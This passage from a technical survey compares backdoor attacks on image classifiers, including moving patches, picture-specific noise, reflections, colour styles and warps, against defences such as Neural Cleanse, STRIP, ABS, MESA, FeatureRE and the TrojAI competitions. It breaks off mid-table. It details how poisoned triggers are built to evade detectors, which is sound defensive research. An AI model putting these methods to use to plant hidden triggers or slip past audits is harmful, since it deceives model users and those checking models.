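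Even this much variation made mirroring the picture (Flip) almost useless as a defense. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, Flip only reduced the ASR to 93.4% for Random Backdoor and 88.6% for c-BaN, compared with 1.1% for a fixed square on the same type of network. Halving the resolution and scaling the picture back up reduced the ASR further, to 57.4% for one attack and 66.5% for the other, but it also lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 percentage points.

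Neural Cleanse classified all of Salem and colleagues' backdoored models as clean on all three datasets, and several had a lower anomaly index than a clean model. ABS, another defense from 2019, scans a model's neurons, derives candidate triggers from them and tries these on clean pictures. It found no backdoors either, but Salem and colleagues could test it only on CIFAR-10, the only dataset its published version supports.

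Salem and colleagues attribute these failures to triggers with no fixed pattern or location and to the use of every label as a target. The second reason alone may explain the Neural Cleanse result, because the anomaly index works only if most labels are clean. Wang and colleagues had already found this limit with fixed patches. Salem and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and ABS only on models with every label as a target, so the results don't show how much the variation in triggers contributed.

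With a single target label, there is reason to expect Neural Cleanse to do better. Let mₖ be the mask for the k-th permitted position and t the target label. If Random Backdoor works perfectly, then

f((1 − mₖ) · x + mₖ · p) = t

for every picture x, every position k and every pattern p. Neural Cleanse only needs to find one small mask and one pattern that work on nearly all pictures, and here there are many. The variation therefore stretches the assumption that one pattern works on all inputs, but doesn't make it false. A defender who recovers one patch could still use it to detect the backdoor, though retraining the model on that patch alone might leave others effective.

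Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. They left Salem and colleagues' attacks out of their tests of sample-specific backdoors, partly because the code was not public and partly because the triggers are not sample-specific.

MNTD, a different type of test, was more successful. It trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, on many clean and backdoored models to distinguish them. Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers for CIFAR-10. The average suspicion score was 67.08 for models with static triggers. With dynamic triggers, it was only 3.05 for Random Backdoor, 0.54 for BaN and 1.47 for c-BaN. At the default threshold, 98% of the meta-classifiers still flagged the Random Backdoor and c-BaN models, and 74% flagged the BaN model. For c-BaN, the share fell to 2% only when the researchers trained a model specifically to deceive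 a meta-classifier.

The formula above also suggests that STRIP should detect many random patches. If a patch works on any picture, it should usually still work when another picture is laid over it, provided it is strong enough. Salem and colleagues tested STRIP only against c-BaN, and they first halved the strength of the patterns to make them more sensitive to blending. On handwritten digits, they also moved the patches from the edges of the picture to the middle, where overlaid digits would cover them. After these changes, the entropies of triggered and clean pictures overlapped for some of the target labels, so a threshold that caught the triggered pictures would also have rejected many clean ones. An attacker can therefore design a moving patch that evades STRIP for some labels, but this test doesn't show that movement alone is enough.

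The evidence that the variation itself causes trouble is better for Februus, a run-time defense that removes the region with the most influence on the prediction and fills in the gap. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR to 0.25% for a static trigger, but only to between 72% and 81.7% for the three dynamic attacks. The reason isn't obvious, since heat maps in the same study show that the triggers strongly influence the models' predictions.

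### Recovering many triggers instead of one

A defender can respond to varying patches by looking for the whole set of patterns that activate the backdoor. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) proposed this in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, before Salem and colleagues published their attacks. Qiao's team had noticed that searching the same model for a trigger gave a different result each time. The attacker had used one patch of three by three pixels, but the searches found many others, some with a higher ASR than the original.

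The model had generalized from its trigger to a family of similar patterns. In one case, a model backdoored with a checkerboard patch also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between. If a defender retrains such a model on one recovered pattern, the original trigger may still work.

The method of Qiao and colleagues, called MESA, trains a small neural network G that turns random numbers z into patches. In simplified form, it minimizes

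max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · H(G(z))

F is the average probability that the backdoored model gives to the target label when the patch is added to randomly chosen clean pictures. The first term penalizes patches for which F is below a chosen level β, such as 0.9, and is 0 for the rest. H estimates the entropy of the patches, which is high when they vary a lot, and the weight α determines how much this variety counts. The network therefore learns to produce patches that work well enough and differ as much as possible. If α is too small, its patches concentrate on a few patterns.

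MESA can repeat this with several values of β and combine the resulting networks. A higher β gives a narrower set of patches by excluding weaker ones. The defender then retrains the model with patches from these networks, as Wang and colleagues did with a single recovered trigger.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 black-and-white patches, chosen to represent all 512 possible patterns when rotations, reflections and inversions count as the same. In each attack, the pattern stayed fixed but its position varied randomly from picture to picture, which is a simple form of dynamic trigger.

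Before the defense, the ASR was between 92.3% and 99.8%. With β at 0.9, MESA reduced it to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case, with no loss of clean accuracy. Retraining on the attacker's actual patch, which a real defender would not have, gave an average ASR of 2.4%. When Qiao and colleagues used only one recovered patch, the ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending heavily on the trigger and on chance.

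MESA had favorable conditions in this experiment because the defender knew the size and shape of the patch and used the same random placement as the attacker. The experiment tested repair more than detection, although MESA did identify the target label clearly. The patches it found for that label had an average ASR above 94.3%, compared with less than 5.8% for the other labels. Qiao and colleagues did not test patches whose pattern also changed from picture to picture. In principle, MESA suits these as well, because each random patch works on many pictures and so would have a high F, unlike a trigger that works on only one picture.

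### Triggers that only work on one picture

In their input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran trained the backdoored model to ignore triggers computed for other pictures. Their results on handwritten digits and German traffic signs were similar to those on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was above 99.5% on both, and the model still classified 95.25% of digits and 96.80% of signs correctly when they carried triggers computed for other pictures.

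Ma and colleagues repeated the attack with Nguyen and Tran's code and extended it to two datasets with larger pictures, VGGFace (faces of 100 people) and 100 classes from ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

| Dataset | ASR with own trigger | Accuracy with borrowed trigger | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
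| Faces (VGGFace) | 98.5% | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 99.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

On ImageNet, a borrowed trigger reduced accuracy by just 2.2 percentage points, so it had almost no effect.

This breaks the assumption behind Neural Cleanse. Let x be a picture with the correct label y, and let x′ be another picture. The attacker wants the model to satisfy two conditions:

f((1 − m(x)) · x + m(x) · p(x)) = t

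f((1 − m(x′)) · x + m(x′) · p(x′)) = y

Each trigger must work on its own picture and fail on any other, so none of them is the single pattern that Neural Cleanse looks for. The search still returns a mask for the target label, because a large enough change will always produce that label, but the mask is no longer unusually small.

In Nguyen and Tran's experiments, the anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all three datasets. They also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the second condition. Its triggers were still computed from individual pictures, but a trigger from one picture now worked on others, cutting accuracy with borrowed triggers to about 10%. Neural Cleanse gave this model an anomaly index of 9.43. Computing triggers from individual pictures therefore defeated the search only when the model also rejected borrowed triggers.

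Defenders can't easily avoid this problem by searching for a trigger on one picture at a time. A small, carefully computed change to a single picture, called an adversarial perturbation, can make even a clean network give the wrong label. Nguyen and Tran point out that input-specific triggers are hard to distinguish from such perturbations. A small mask that works on just one picture is therefore not good evidence of a backdoor, although it would be if it worked on thousands.

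STRIP fails because it changes the picture that the trigger has to match. If a photograph of a dog has its own trigger and STRIP lays a photograph of a truck over it, the trigger is still partly visible, but it no longer matches the blended picture. The backdoor usually stays inactive, so the model's prediction is as uncertain as it would be for any other blend. On all three datasets, the entropies of triggered pictures covered a similar range to those from a clean model, so no entropy threshold would be useful for detecting them.

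Fine-Pruning also failed to remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier. As Nguyen and Tran pruned neurons, clean accuracy was never substantially higher than the attack success rate. This may be because the model has to compare the trigger with the content of the picture, which requires the neurons that recognize that content. Heat maps of the model's attention had focused on the trigger in earlier attacks, but here they spread across the picture.

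Nguyen and Tran also tried to disrupt the trigger by changing the pictures. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. Reducing the number of colors also failed. Both changes leave the trigger in place, as did the noise and color shifts that had failed against static patches. Nguyen and Tran don't report a test of Flip or ShrinkPad, so a defense that moves the whole picture might still work.

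### Different noise in every picture

Nguyen and Tran's attacker has to control the whole training process. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who can only tamper with the training data can also use a different trigger for each picture.

In this attack, usually known as ISSBA, a neural network hides a short text string in each picture as faint noise. The string is always the same, but the noise depends on the picture. Because the noise also covers the whole picture, the trigger is both functional and dynamic.

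Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 classes from ImageNet and on faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M. With ResNet-18, the ASR was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on faces, and clean accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model. They argue that the main defenses fail because they all assume every poisoned picture has the same trigger.

Their pruning results support this. When they removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the attack success rate of ISSBA stayed above 95% on both datasets, while that of a faint fixed square fell below 10%. They suggest that a network needs only a few separate neurons to recognize a simple fixed pattern, while more complicated triggers probably share neurons with ordinary pictures.

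The evidence on STRIP is less direct. Pictures with ISSBA noise had higher entropies than pictures with a fixed square, so they were harder to detect, but whether STRIP misses them depends on how their entropies compare with those of clean pictures. The test of Spectral Signatures was also limited, with a sample of about 50 clean and 50 poisoned pictures. The clean ones had unexpectedly high outlier scores, which would lead the method to remove the wrong pictures.

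Whether Neural Cleanse works depends largely on whether one picture's trigger also works on another. Li and colleagues define a sample-specific trigger as one that differs between any two pictures. Nguyen and Tran's definition is stricter because it also requires that a trigger taken from one picture fail on another. Li and colleagues' triggers for faces didn't meet that requirement. When they added one picture's noise to another, the attack success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces.

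They suggest this happened because most faces have similar features, so noise computed for one face also works on others. That may be part of the explanation, but training can limit this reuse. Ma and colleagues trained a model for VGGFace with a penalty on reuse, and it classified 82.5% of faces correctly when they carried a trigger computed for another face. ISSBA doesn't include such a penalty because its attacker only supplies the data.

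Li and colleagues' mixed results for Neural Cleanse fit this. With ResNet-18, ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than the fixed squares on both ImageNet and the face dataset. With VGG-16, it again had a lower index on ImageNet, but on faces it had the highest index of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still consider ISSBA more resistant in this case, because the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered was meaningless and looked nothing like ISSBA's noise.

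This is a good argument about repair but a weaker one about detection. A defender deciding whether to reject a model can use a high anomaly index without having an accurate copy of the trigger. Neural Cleanse had already detected one of Wang and colleagues' face models with a pattern unlike the attacker's. If noise from one face works on almost every other face, a single pattern that works on all of them may well exist, even if it doesn't resemble the noise. Li and colleagues measured the reuse of triggers on ResNet-18 but found the high index on VGG-16, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

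## Why did triggers spread over the whole image defeat them?

A trigger that changes the whole image can evade the first defenses even if it is the same for every input. Neural Cleanse is the least effective against such triggers because it searches for a small patch, but some also evade STRIP and Fine-Pruning. How well the defenses work depends partly on how closely the trigger resembles a patch.

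### From faint overlays to new colors

A blended trigger is still a fixed pattern, but it is faint and covers the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only add a few pictures to the training data. In a training set of about 600,000 pictures of faces, around 50 poisoned ones were enough for a pattern trigger to reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

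Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a fixed signal v to the picture instead of mixing in a second picture:

T(x) = x + v, where v(j) = Δ · sin(2πfj / w)

Here j is the column of a pixel, w is the width of the picture, f is the number of waves and Δ is their strength. The attack on traffic signs used an f of 6 and a Δ of 20, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. This trigger looks like six faint vertical stripes.

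This attack, usually known as SIG, is clean-label. Barni and colleagues added the stripes to 20% of the training pictures in the target class and left the labels unchanged. A backdoor is harder to plant this way because the network can already recognize those pictures without the stripes. When the target was a danger sign, the ASR was 26% with the weakest stripes they tried at test time and 78% with the strongest. These figures are averages over only the seven classes where the attack worked best.

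Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated the reflections in photographs taken through a window. Their attack, Refool, dims or blurs a second photograph, or doubles it as thick glass would, and adds it to the original image. The second photograph comes from a set of 200, so the trigger is dynamic as well as functional. It isn't input-specific, because any reflection can go on any picture. When reflections were added to 20% of the target class's training images and the labels were left correct, the ASR in their main tests ranged from 75.2% to 91.7% across five datasets.

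Color filters are even less like a patch because they add no second image. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used style transfer, a more complicated relative of the filter. In this attack, called DFST, a neural network redraws each picture as if it had been taken at sunset. The style is always the same, but the change to each pixel depends on what the picture shows. After the initial poisoning, the ASR was between 85.2% and 99.9% on nine models.

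Mirroring or shrinking the picture works well against a fixed patch but does little against a trigger spread over the whole image. Mirroring a picture with sunset colors, for example, doesn't remove the colors. In one of Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign models, Flip reduced the ASR from 99% to 98%, and ShrinkPad with four pixels reduced it only to 93%.

### Moving pixels instead of recoloring them

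The warp in *WaNet* adds no pattern and applies no color rule. It takes each pixel's value from a slightly different place in the original picture:

T(x)(u) = x(u + M(u))

Here u is a position in the picture, and the warping field M gives a small displacement M(u) at that position. If the new position falls between pixels, the value is an average of the nearest pixel values. M is smooth, so neighboring points move by similar amounts. Nguyen and Tran chose random displacements for a four-by-four grid of points and interpolated between them to cover the whole picture. They used the same M for every picture, in training and in the attack.

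The operation is therefore constant, but its effect on the pixels is not. For a small displacement,

T(x)(u) − x(u) ≈ M(u) · ∇x(u)

where ∇x(u) measures how quickly the picture changes around u. In a clear sky this is almost zero, so the warp changes nothing there. At the edge of a traffic sign it is large.

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 20, 20, 20, 220 and 220, and the warp takes each value from a quarter of a pixel further right. The third pixel becomes three quarters of 20 plus one quarter of 220, which is 70, and the others stay the same. In another picture, where the edge is one pixel further left, the second pixel becomes 70 and the third stays at 220.

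Nguyen and Tran also trained the model to give the correct label when a picture carried a different warp, made by adding random noise to M. They call this the noise mode. The table shows the results on their four datasets.

| Dataset | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.86% | 99.52% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 94.15% | 93.55% |
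| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.78% | 98.97% | 98.01% |
| Portraits (CelebA) | 99.33% | 78.99% | 76.74% |

Nguyen and Tran also showed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The backdoor still worked on the photographs, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%.

To test whether people notice the warp, they made a triggered version of each of 25 traffic-sign pictures and asked 40 people which of the 50 pictures were genuine. They repeated the test with four other types of trigger. The participants learned beforehand how each attack works. The table shows how often the participants were wrong.

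| Trigger | Triggered pictures | Clean pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Refool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Participants overlooked patches more often than blends, stripes or reflections, so spreading a trigger over the whole image doesn't in itself make it hard to see. The warp was much harder to spot, but "imperceptible", the word in the paper's title, is too strong, because participants recognized 61.4% of the warped signs, while guessing would have given about 50%. One clue was a round sign that was no longer perfectly round.

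The early defenses did worse than the participants. STRIP couldn't separate warped pictures from clean ones because their entropies covered a similar range. A faint cartoon remains when STRIP lays another picture over it, but a warp exists only in the positions of edges and shapes. The second picture adds edges that M has not moved, so the model no longer recognizes the mixture as warped.

Fine-Pruning failed much as it had against input-specific triggers, because clean accuracy was never considerably higher than the ASR during pruning. Nguyen and Tran also tried Spectral Signatures on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images from CIFAR-10, and the two groups overlapped completely. They suggest that earlier backdoors produced a separate group because a few neurons dominated, which isn't the case here.

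Neural Cleanse, the fourth defense Nguyen and Tran tested, classified all the WaNet models as clean. They conclude that no existing algorithm can recognize or mitigate their backdoor, but their four tests don't support such a broad claim. For instance, they don't report results for ABS, Activation Clustering or ShrinkPad.

### How the size penalty misleads the search

Neural Cleanse missed other functional triggers too. Its anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 for Refool on all five datasets and was between 1.3 and 1.9 for DFST on all nine models.

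In the invented example with ten labels, the target label had a mask size of 12, and the other labels had mask sizes between 60 and 75. Suppose the attacker uses a warp instead of a patch, and the search returns a mask size of 64 for the target label. The ten sizes are then 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 and 75.

The median is still 67. The distances from it are 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the median absolute deviation is 3.5. The target label scores 3 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 0.6. The smallest mask, with a size of 60, belongs to a clean label that scores about 1.3. No score is above 2, so the test flags no label. A defender who picked the label with the smallest mask would also suspect the wrong one.

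The target label's mask is an ordinary size because the search can only produce patches. If no small patch activates the backdoor, the search has to cover enough of each picture with features of the target class, as it does for a clean label. Nguyen and Tran's patterns for the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The pattern from a clean model was shaped like an airplane, and the one from the WaNet model looked similar.

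The penalty can also steer the search away from the real trigger, even when the patch formula can express it. For a blended trigger, the mask size |m| is the blend strength times the number of pixels. On a 32-by-32 image, a cartoon blended in at 10% strength has a mask size of about 102, the same as an opaque square of roughly ten by ten pixels, and at 30% strength the size is about 307. If a smaller pattern also produces the target label, the penalty will favor that pattern over the real trigger.

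In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, detection failed when the square was larger than 196 pixels. If the same limit applied to blends, Neural Cleanse could detect the cartoon at 10% but not at 30%. This is only a rough guide, because the limit comes from tests with white squares, but it suggests that making a blend fainter, which hides it from people, could make it easier for Neural Cleanse to find.

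To write a sunset style or a warp as a mask and a pattern, even for one picture, the defender would generally have to set the mask to 1 wherever the picture might change. On a 32-by-32 picture, that gives a mask size of up to 1,024, however subtle the change is. Cheng and colleagues say Neural Cleanse missed their attack because the change covers the whole image, which makes the corresponding pattern very large.

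### When no mask and pattern can express the trigger

A better size penalty would not solve a second problem, which is that the patch formula, with a fixed m and p, computes each new pixel value only from the old value of that pixel. If two pictures have the same value at some position, they must also have the same value there after the trigger is applied.

A warp breaks this rule because the new value depends on the neighboring pixels. In the example above, the third pixel changed from 20 to 70 because there was an edge beside it. In a picture where the whole row is 20, it would stay at 20. The formula would need

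(1 − m) · 20 + m · p = 70 and (1 − m) · 20 + m · p = 20

at the same pixel, which is impossible. A sepia filter breaks the rule in a different way. It calculates the new amount of red from the old amounts of red, green and blue, so two pixels with the same red but different greens end up with different reds.

Simpler filters can fit the formula. Darkening a picture by 20% multiplies every value by 0.8, which is the same as blending it with a black picture at 20% strength. So a defender who knows only that a trigger is a filter can't tell whether a mask and a pattern could represent it.

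Size is the only problem that blended triggers pose for Neural Cleanse. The attacker's mask m and pattern p are among the candidates in its search, and they work on nearly every picture. But the search may settle on something smaller, or the mask it finds may not be unusually small.

SIG is in almost the same position. Blending moves a pixel by m · (p − x), so the change depends on the pixel's brightness, whereas SIG adds the same amount whatever the brightness. A white pattern with m at 0.16 would brighten a medium-gray pixel by about 20 levels, a black one by about 41 and a white one not at all. This is a crude copy of a stripe, but a defender could search for a fixed signal v directly, without a mask. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) mixed its sine waves into the picture at 10% strength instead of adding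 them, so that one formula covered both the waves and its opaque squares.

Each Refool reflection is also a fixed image added to the picture, so the formula can approximate it about as well as SIG. As with random patches, Neural Cleanse would only need to find one reflection that works on every picture. But Wang and colleagues' search requires a pattern that works on more than 99% of clean pictures, and Refool's ASR was at most 91.7% in Liu and colleagues' main tests. Even the attacker's own reflections might fall short at their usual strength, which is another possible reason for the low anomaly index.

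The two problems call for different defenses. For a blend, it might be enough to replace the size penalty with another measure, such as how visible the change is. For a warp or a sepia filter, the search has to consider transformations of the image instead of masks and patterns. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues similarly puts blends and geometric warps in separate categories of trigger.

### Functional triggers that early defenses could handle

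Early defenses worked against some functional triggers. STRIP had caught a cartoon trigger at 30% strength, and SIG was fairly easy to remove. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a backdoored traffic-sign model on clean pictures, the ASR of SIG fell from 73% to 25% after four passes through the data, while that of Refool was still above 60% after fifteen. When they instead pruned half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the ASR of SIG fell to 16.5%. Refool's stayed much higher until they had removed 80% of the neurons.

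Liu and colleagues believe Refool lasts longer because reflections are natural features, which retraining on clean pictures doesn't easily erase. This is plausible, but they kept the earlier layers fixed during retraining, so the test may understate what full retraining could do.

A defender who knows the exact form of SIG can also undo it by subtracting the wave. When Liu and colleagues subtracted it from the poisoned training pictures and trained a new traffic-sign model, the ASR was 17.3%. For Refool, they used software that removes reflections, which lowered the ASR only from 91.7% to 85.0%. The software worked better on ImageNet photographs, lowering the ASR from 82.1% to 36.9% with the same type of network.

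Truong and colleagues had more success with retraining. They compared squares, sine waves and another faint overlay on CIFAR-10 and on flower photographs, using three types of network. Further training on clean pictures sharply reduced the ASR for all three networks without lowering accuracy. The highest remaining rate they mention, almost 20%, was for a square, not an overlay.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose white squares kept an ASR above 93% after retraining on clean pictures. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues usually trained once on a tenth of the training set, whereas Truong and colleagues trained for several rounds on a clean set about a quarter the size of the poisoned one. Many of Truong and colleagues' backdoors were also weaker before retraining.

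Simple filters can also be fragile. Cheng and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on correctly labeled pictures with small changes designed to mislead it. The stronger of two versions reduced the ASR of a simple color filter from about 99% to 42–44% on three traffic-sign models. Patches and DFST were almost unaffected.

Even the warp and the sunset style were detectable at first. Nguyen and Tran also trained WaNet models without the noise mode. These models had similar clean accuracy and ASR to the final ones, but Neural Cleanse flagged them. For the target label "airplane", it recovered a few scattered points, a far smaller pattern than it recovered from a clean model. The network had learned to recognize traces that the warp left in individual pixels instead of the warp itself, and a small pattern could imitate those traces. The noise mode, which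 trains the network on other warps with correct labels, probably removed this shortcut because those warps leave similar traces, which therefore no longer predicted the target label.

Similarly, after DFST's initial poisoning, one model responded to a simple purplish tint as well as to the full sunset style. ABS, which looks for simple filters as well as patches, detected a backdoor in five of the six models for small pictures but in none of the three for larger ones. Cheng and colleagues then generated pictures with such simple substitutes for the trigger, labeled them correctly, and retrained the models on them. They repeated this until they could find no more substitutes, and ABS then missed the backdoors in all nine models.

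## Can a finished model be tested for a trigger that is not a patch?

A defender can often detect filters, warps and even input-specific triggers in a finished model, but searching for a small patch usually misses them. Later methods search for a wider range of input changes, or learn to recognize backdoored models without looking for a trigger. The main drawback is a higher risk of false alarms, because clean models also have input changes that force a particular label.

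ABS, published in 2019, looks for simple filters as well as patches. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of a single label rises sharply, whatever the picture shows. A neuron with this effect may carry a backdoor, so ABS uses it to derive a candidate trigger. The method should work best when a backdoor depends on very few neurons, and Nguyen and Tran believe their warp-based backdoor does not.

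### Searching latent features instead of pixels

A warp changes the pixels of each picture differently, but a backdoored network still gives all the warped pictures the same label. The network must turn these different changes into a similar signal somewhere in its inner layers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) builds a detection method, FeatureRE, on this idea.

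They first trained CIFAR-10 models with six types of trigger, including a patch, a filter, a warp and Nguyen and Tran's input-specific trigger. In the last convolutional layer of each model, they picked out the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor. Most triggered pictures produced a similar level of activity in these neurons regardless of what else they showed, while clean pictures did not. This fits how a backdoor works, because if the trigger determines the label whatever the picture contains, the features that represent the trigger should not depend much on those that represent the content.

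The pattern has a simple geometric description. Suppose a layer has only three features, so that each picture is a point in three-dimensional space. The first two features depend on the content of the picture, and the trigger always sets the third to 5. All the triggered pictures then lie on a flat plane at height 5, while clean pictures have many different heights. In a space with more dimensions, the equivalent of this plane is a hyperplane. FeatureRE describes it as

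H = {a : m · a = m · q}

where a stands for the latent features of a picture. The mask m marks the features that the trigger fixes, and q holds their fixed values. This is much like the patch formula, except that the mask and the pattern now apply to features instead of pixels.

A search for m and q alone would prove little. Anyone who can overwrite enough features in a late layer can force almost any label, even in a clean network. FeatureRE therefore also looks for a transformation F of the picture that produces the required features. A second neural network serves as F, so the change can differ from picture to picture. For each label t, the search looks for the F and m that minimize

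Σ ℓ(t, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · q))

Here A is the part of the classifier up to the last convolutional layer, B is the rest, and the sum runs over the clean pictures x. The loss ℓ works as in Neural Cleanse. Because q is the average of the features A(F(x)) of the transformed pictures, the search can't set it independently of F.

The solution must also meet three constraints. F(x) must stay similar to x, because an attacker wants the trigger to be inconspicuous. The features marked by the mask must vary little among the transformed pictures, which keeps those pictures close to a single hyperplane. Finally, the mask may cover only a small share of the features, 5% by default. The second constraint matters most for dynamic triggers, because it requires consistent features inside the network but lets the pixel pattern vary.

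FeatureRE flags a label if overwriting the masked features with q produces that label for more than 80% of pictures. Neural Cleanse instead compares each label with the others, so it becomes unreliable when many labels are targets. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on ten CIFAR-10 models in which every label was a target. It detected nine of them and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

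The main comparison used 20 CIFAR-10 models for each of four triggers, plus 20 clean models. The defender had ten clean pictures per class. Neural Cleanse was not tested, but K-Arm, a faster method of the same type, was. TABOR and DeepInspect also search for a trigger in the pixels. The table shows how many models each method flagged.

| Models (20 of each) | ABS | K-Arm | TABOR | DeepInspect | FeatureRE |
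|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Input-specific | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All five methods did well on patches. ABS was the only older method to detect more than half of the filters, which supports its reputation as an exception among the early defenses. But it missed almost all the input-specific triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues report accuracy over clean and backdoored models together, which makes the older methods look better than they are. ABS has an accuracy of 58% on input-specific triggers, but a test that never flagged anything would score 50%.

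With 20 models of each type, the difference between 18 and 20 detections could easily be chance, but the difference between 19 and 4 is much too large for that. FeatureRE also did well in several smaller tests. It detected nine of ten handwritten-digit models with warp triggers, eight of ten German traffic-sign models with the same kind of trigger, and all ten CIFAR-10 models with SIG's stripes. On ImageNet, it detected four of five models with ISSBA's picture-dependent noise and raised no false alarms on five clean models.

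The mask also helps repair the model. Wang, Mei and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations it marked. In the CIFAR-10 models with input-specific triggers, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 92.4% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy only fell from 91.6% to 91.4%. Fine-Pruning had failed to remove this type of backdoor without ruining the classifier. A small group of features apparently does control the backdoor, but the neurons behind it are not the idle ones that Fine-Pruning removes first.

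An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can make detection harder. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models with an additional penalty that mixed the backdoor's features with those of ordinary content. FeatureRE's accuracy then fell to 65%, compared with 98% for ordinary patch backdoors. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the ASR fell from 99.98% to 93.7%. They see this as evidence that a successful backdoor must leave a separate pattern in the last convolutional layer. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that this way of hiding the pattern lowers both clean accuracy and the ASR. A backdoor that works 93.7% of the time is still useful to an attacker, and a customer who doesn't know what accuracy to expect might accept 87.4%.

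### Applying the patch formula to another representation

Another way to widen the search is to keep the mask and the pattern but change how the computer represents the picture. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a method of this type called UNICORN (2023). It assumes that every trigger replaces part of the input in some representation, though not necessarily in the pixels. In the notation of the patch formula, this gives

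T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)

where φ converts the picture into the other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula.

SIG's stripes show why the choice of representation matters. In pixels, the six vertical waves cover almost the whole picture, so a search that penalizes large masks may well miss them. If the picture is instead written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, the stripes affect only one frequency, and the mask becomes very small. A warp has no such obvious representation, so the search has to find one.

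UNICORN therefore optimizes the conversion, the mask and the pattern together. Like FeatureRE, it uses the network's inner layers, with constraints that separate the features affected by the backdoor from the rest. In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.6%. The triggers thus worked on backdoored models, which is important for repair. But 95.6% isn't a detection rate, which would also depend on how often the same search finds an effective trigger in a clean model.

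### Recognizing backdoored models from examples

A defender can avoid these choices by not searching for a trigger. MNTD, which detected many of Salem and colleagues' dynamic patches, trains its meta-classifier on the example models' outputs for a set of inputs. The defender then runs the same inputs through the suspect model. The form of the trigger matters only through the examples that the meta-classifier learned from.

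Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the meta-classifier on 20 models with a warping trigger and 20 clean ones. It found 16 of the backdoors but flagged four clean models. FeatureRE found 18 and flagged no clean models. In a separate test, ULP, which also learns from example models, found only one of 20 warping backdoors, so training on examples does not guarantee success.

The example models used to train a meta-classifier must resemble the suspect model. This is practical for a small classifier, but for a large model it could mean training hundreds of expensive copies. Two competitions involving object detectors, which locate and label several objects in a picture, showed this difficulty. Reese and colleagues report that the earlier one used two network designs and one dataset, which favored meta-classifiers. ODSCAN, which searches for patches, came second. In the later competition, which had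 more varied designs and datasets, ODSCAN came first by a wide margin.

### Testing the detectors on hidden models

Both competitions were part of TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 and run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One advantage over most published experiments was that the researchers who designed a detector did not choose the models used to test it. Teams received example models and submitted their software, which the US standards agency NIST ran on models the teams could not see. Over the whole program, the organizers created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

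The program started with image classifiers. In the early rounds, the organizers placed an invented traffic sign in front of a street scene and used a colored polygon as the trigger, either on the sign or in the background. Some models had up to four triggers. Many triggers worked only under certain conditions, such as on one class of sign, in one part of the picture or in one color. To teach a model these conditions, the organizers added correctly labeled pictures in which the polygon appeared but the condition was not met.

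Other models had functional triggers, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture. Reese and colleagues call these "instagram-triggers" after the photo app's filters.

The table shows how well three teams' search methods did in the image classification rounds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A dash means the report gives no score.

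| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
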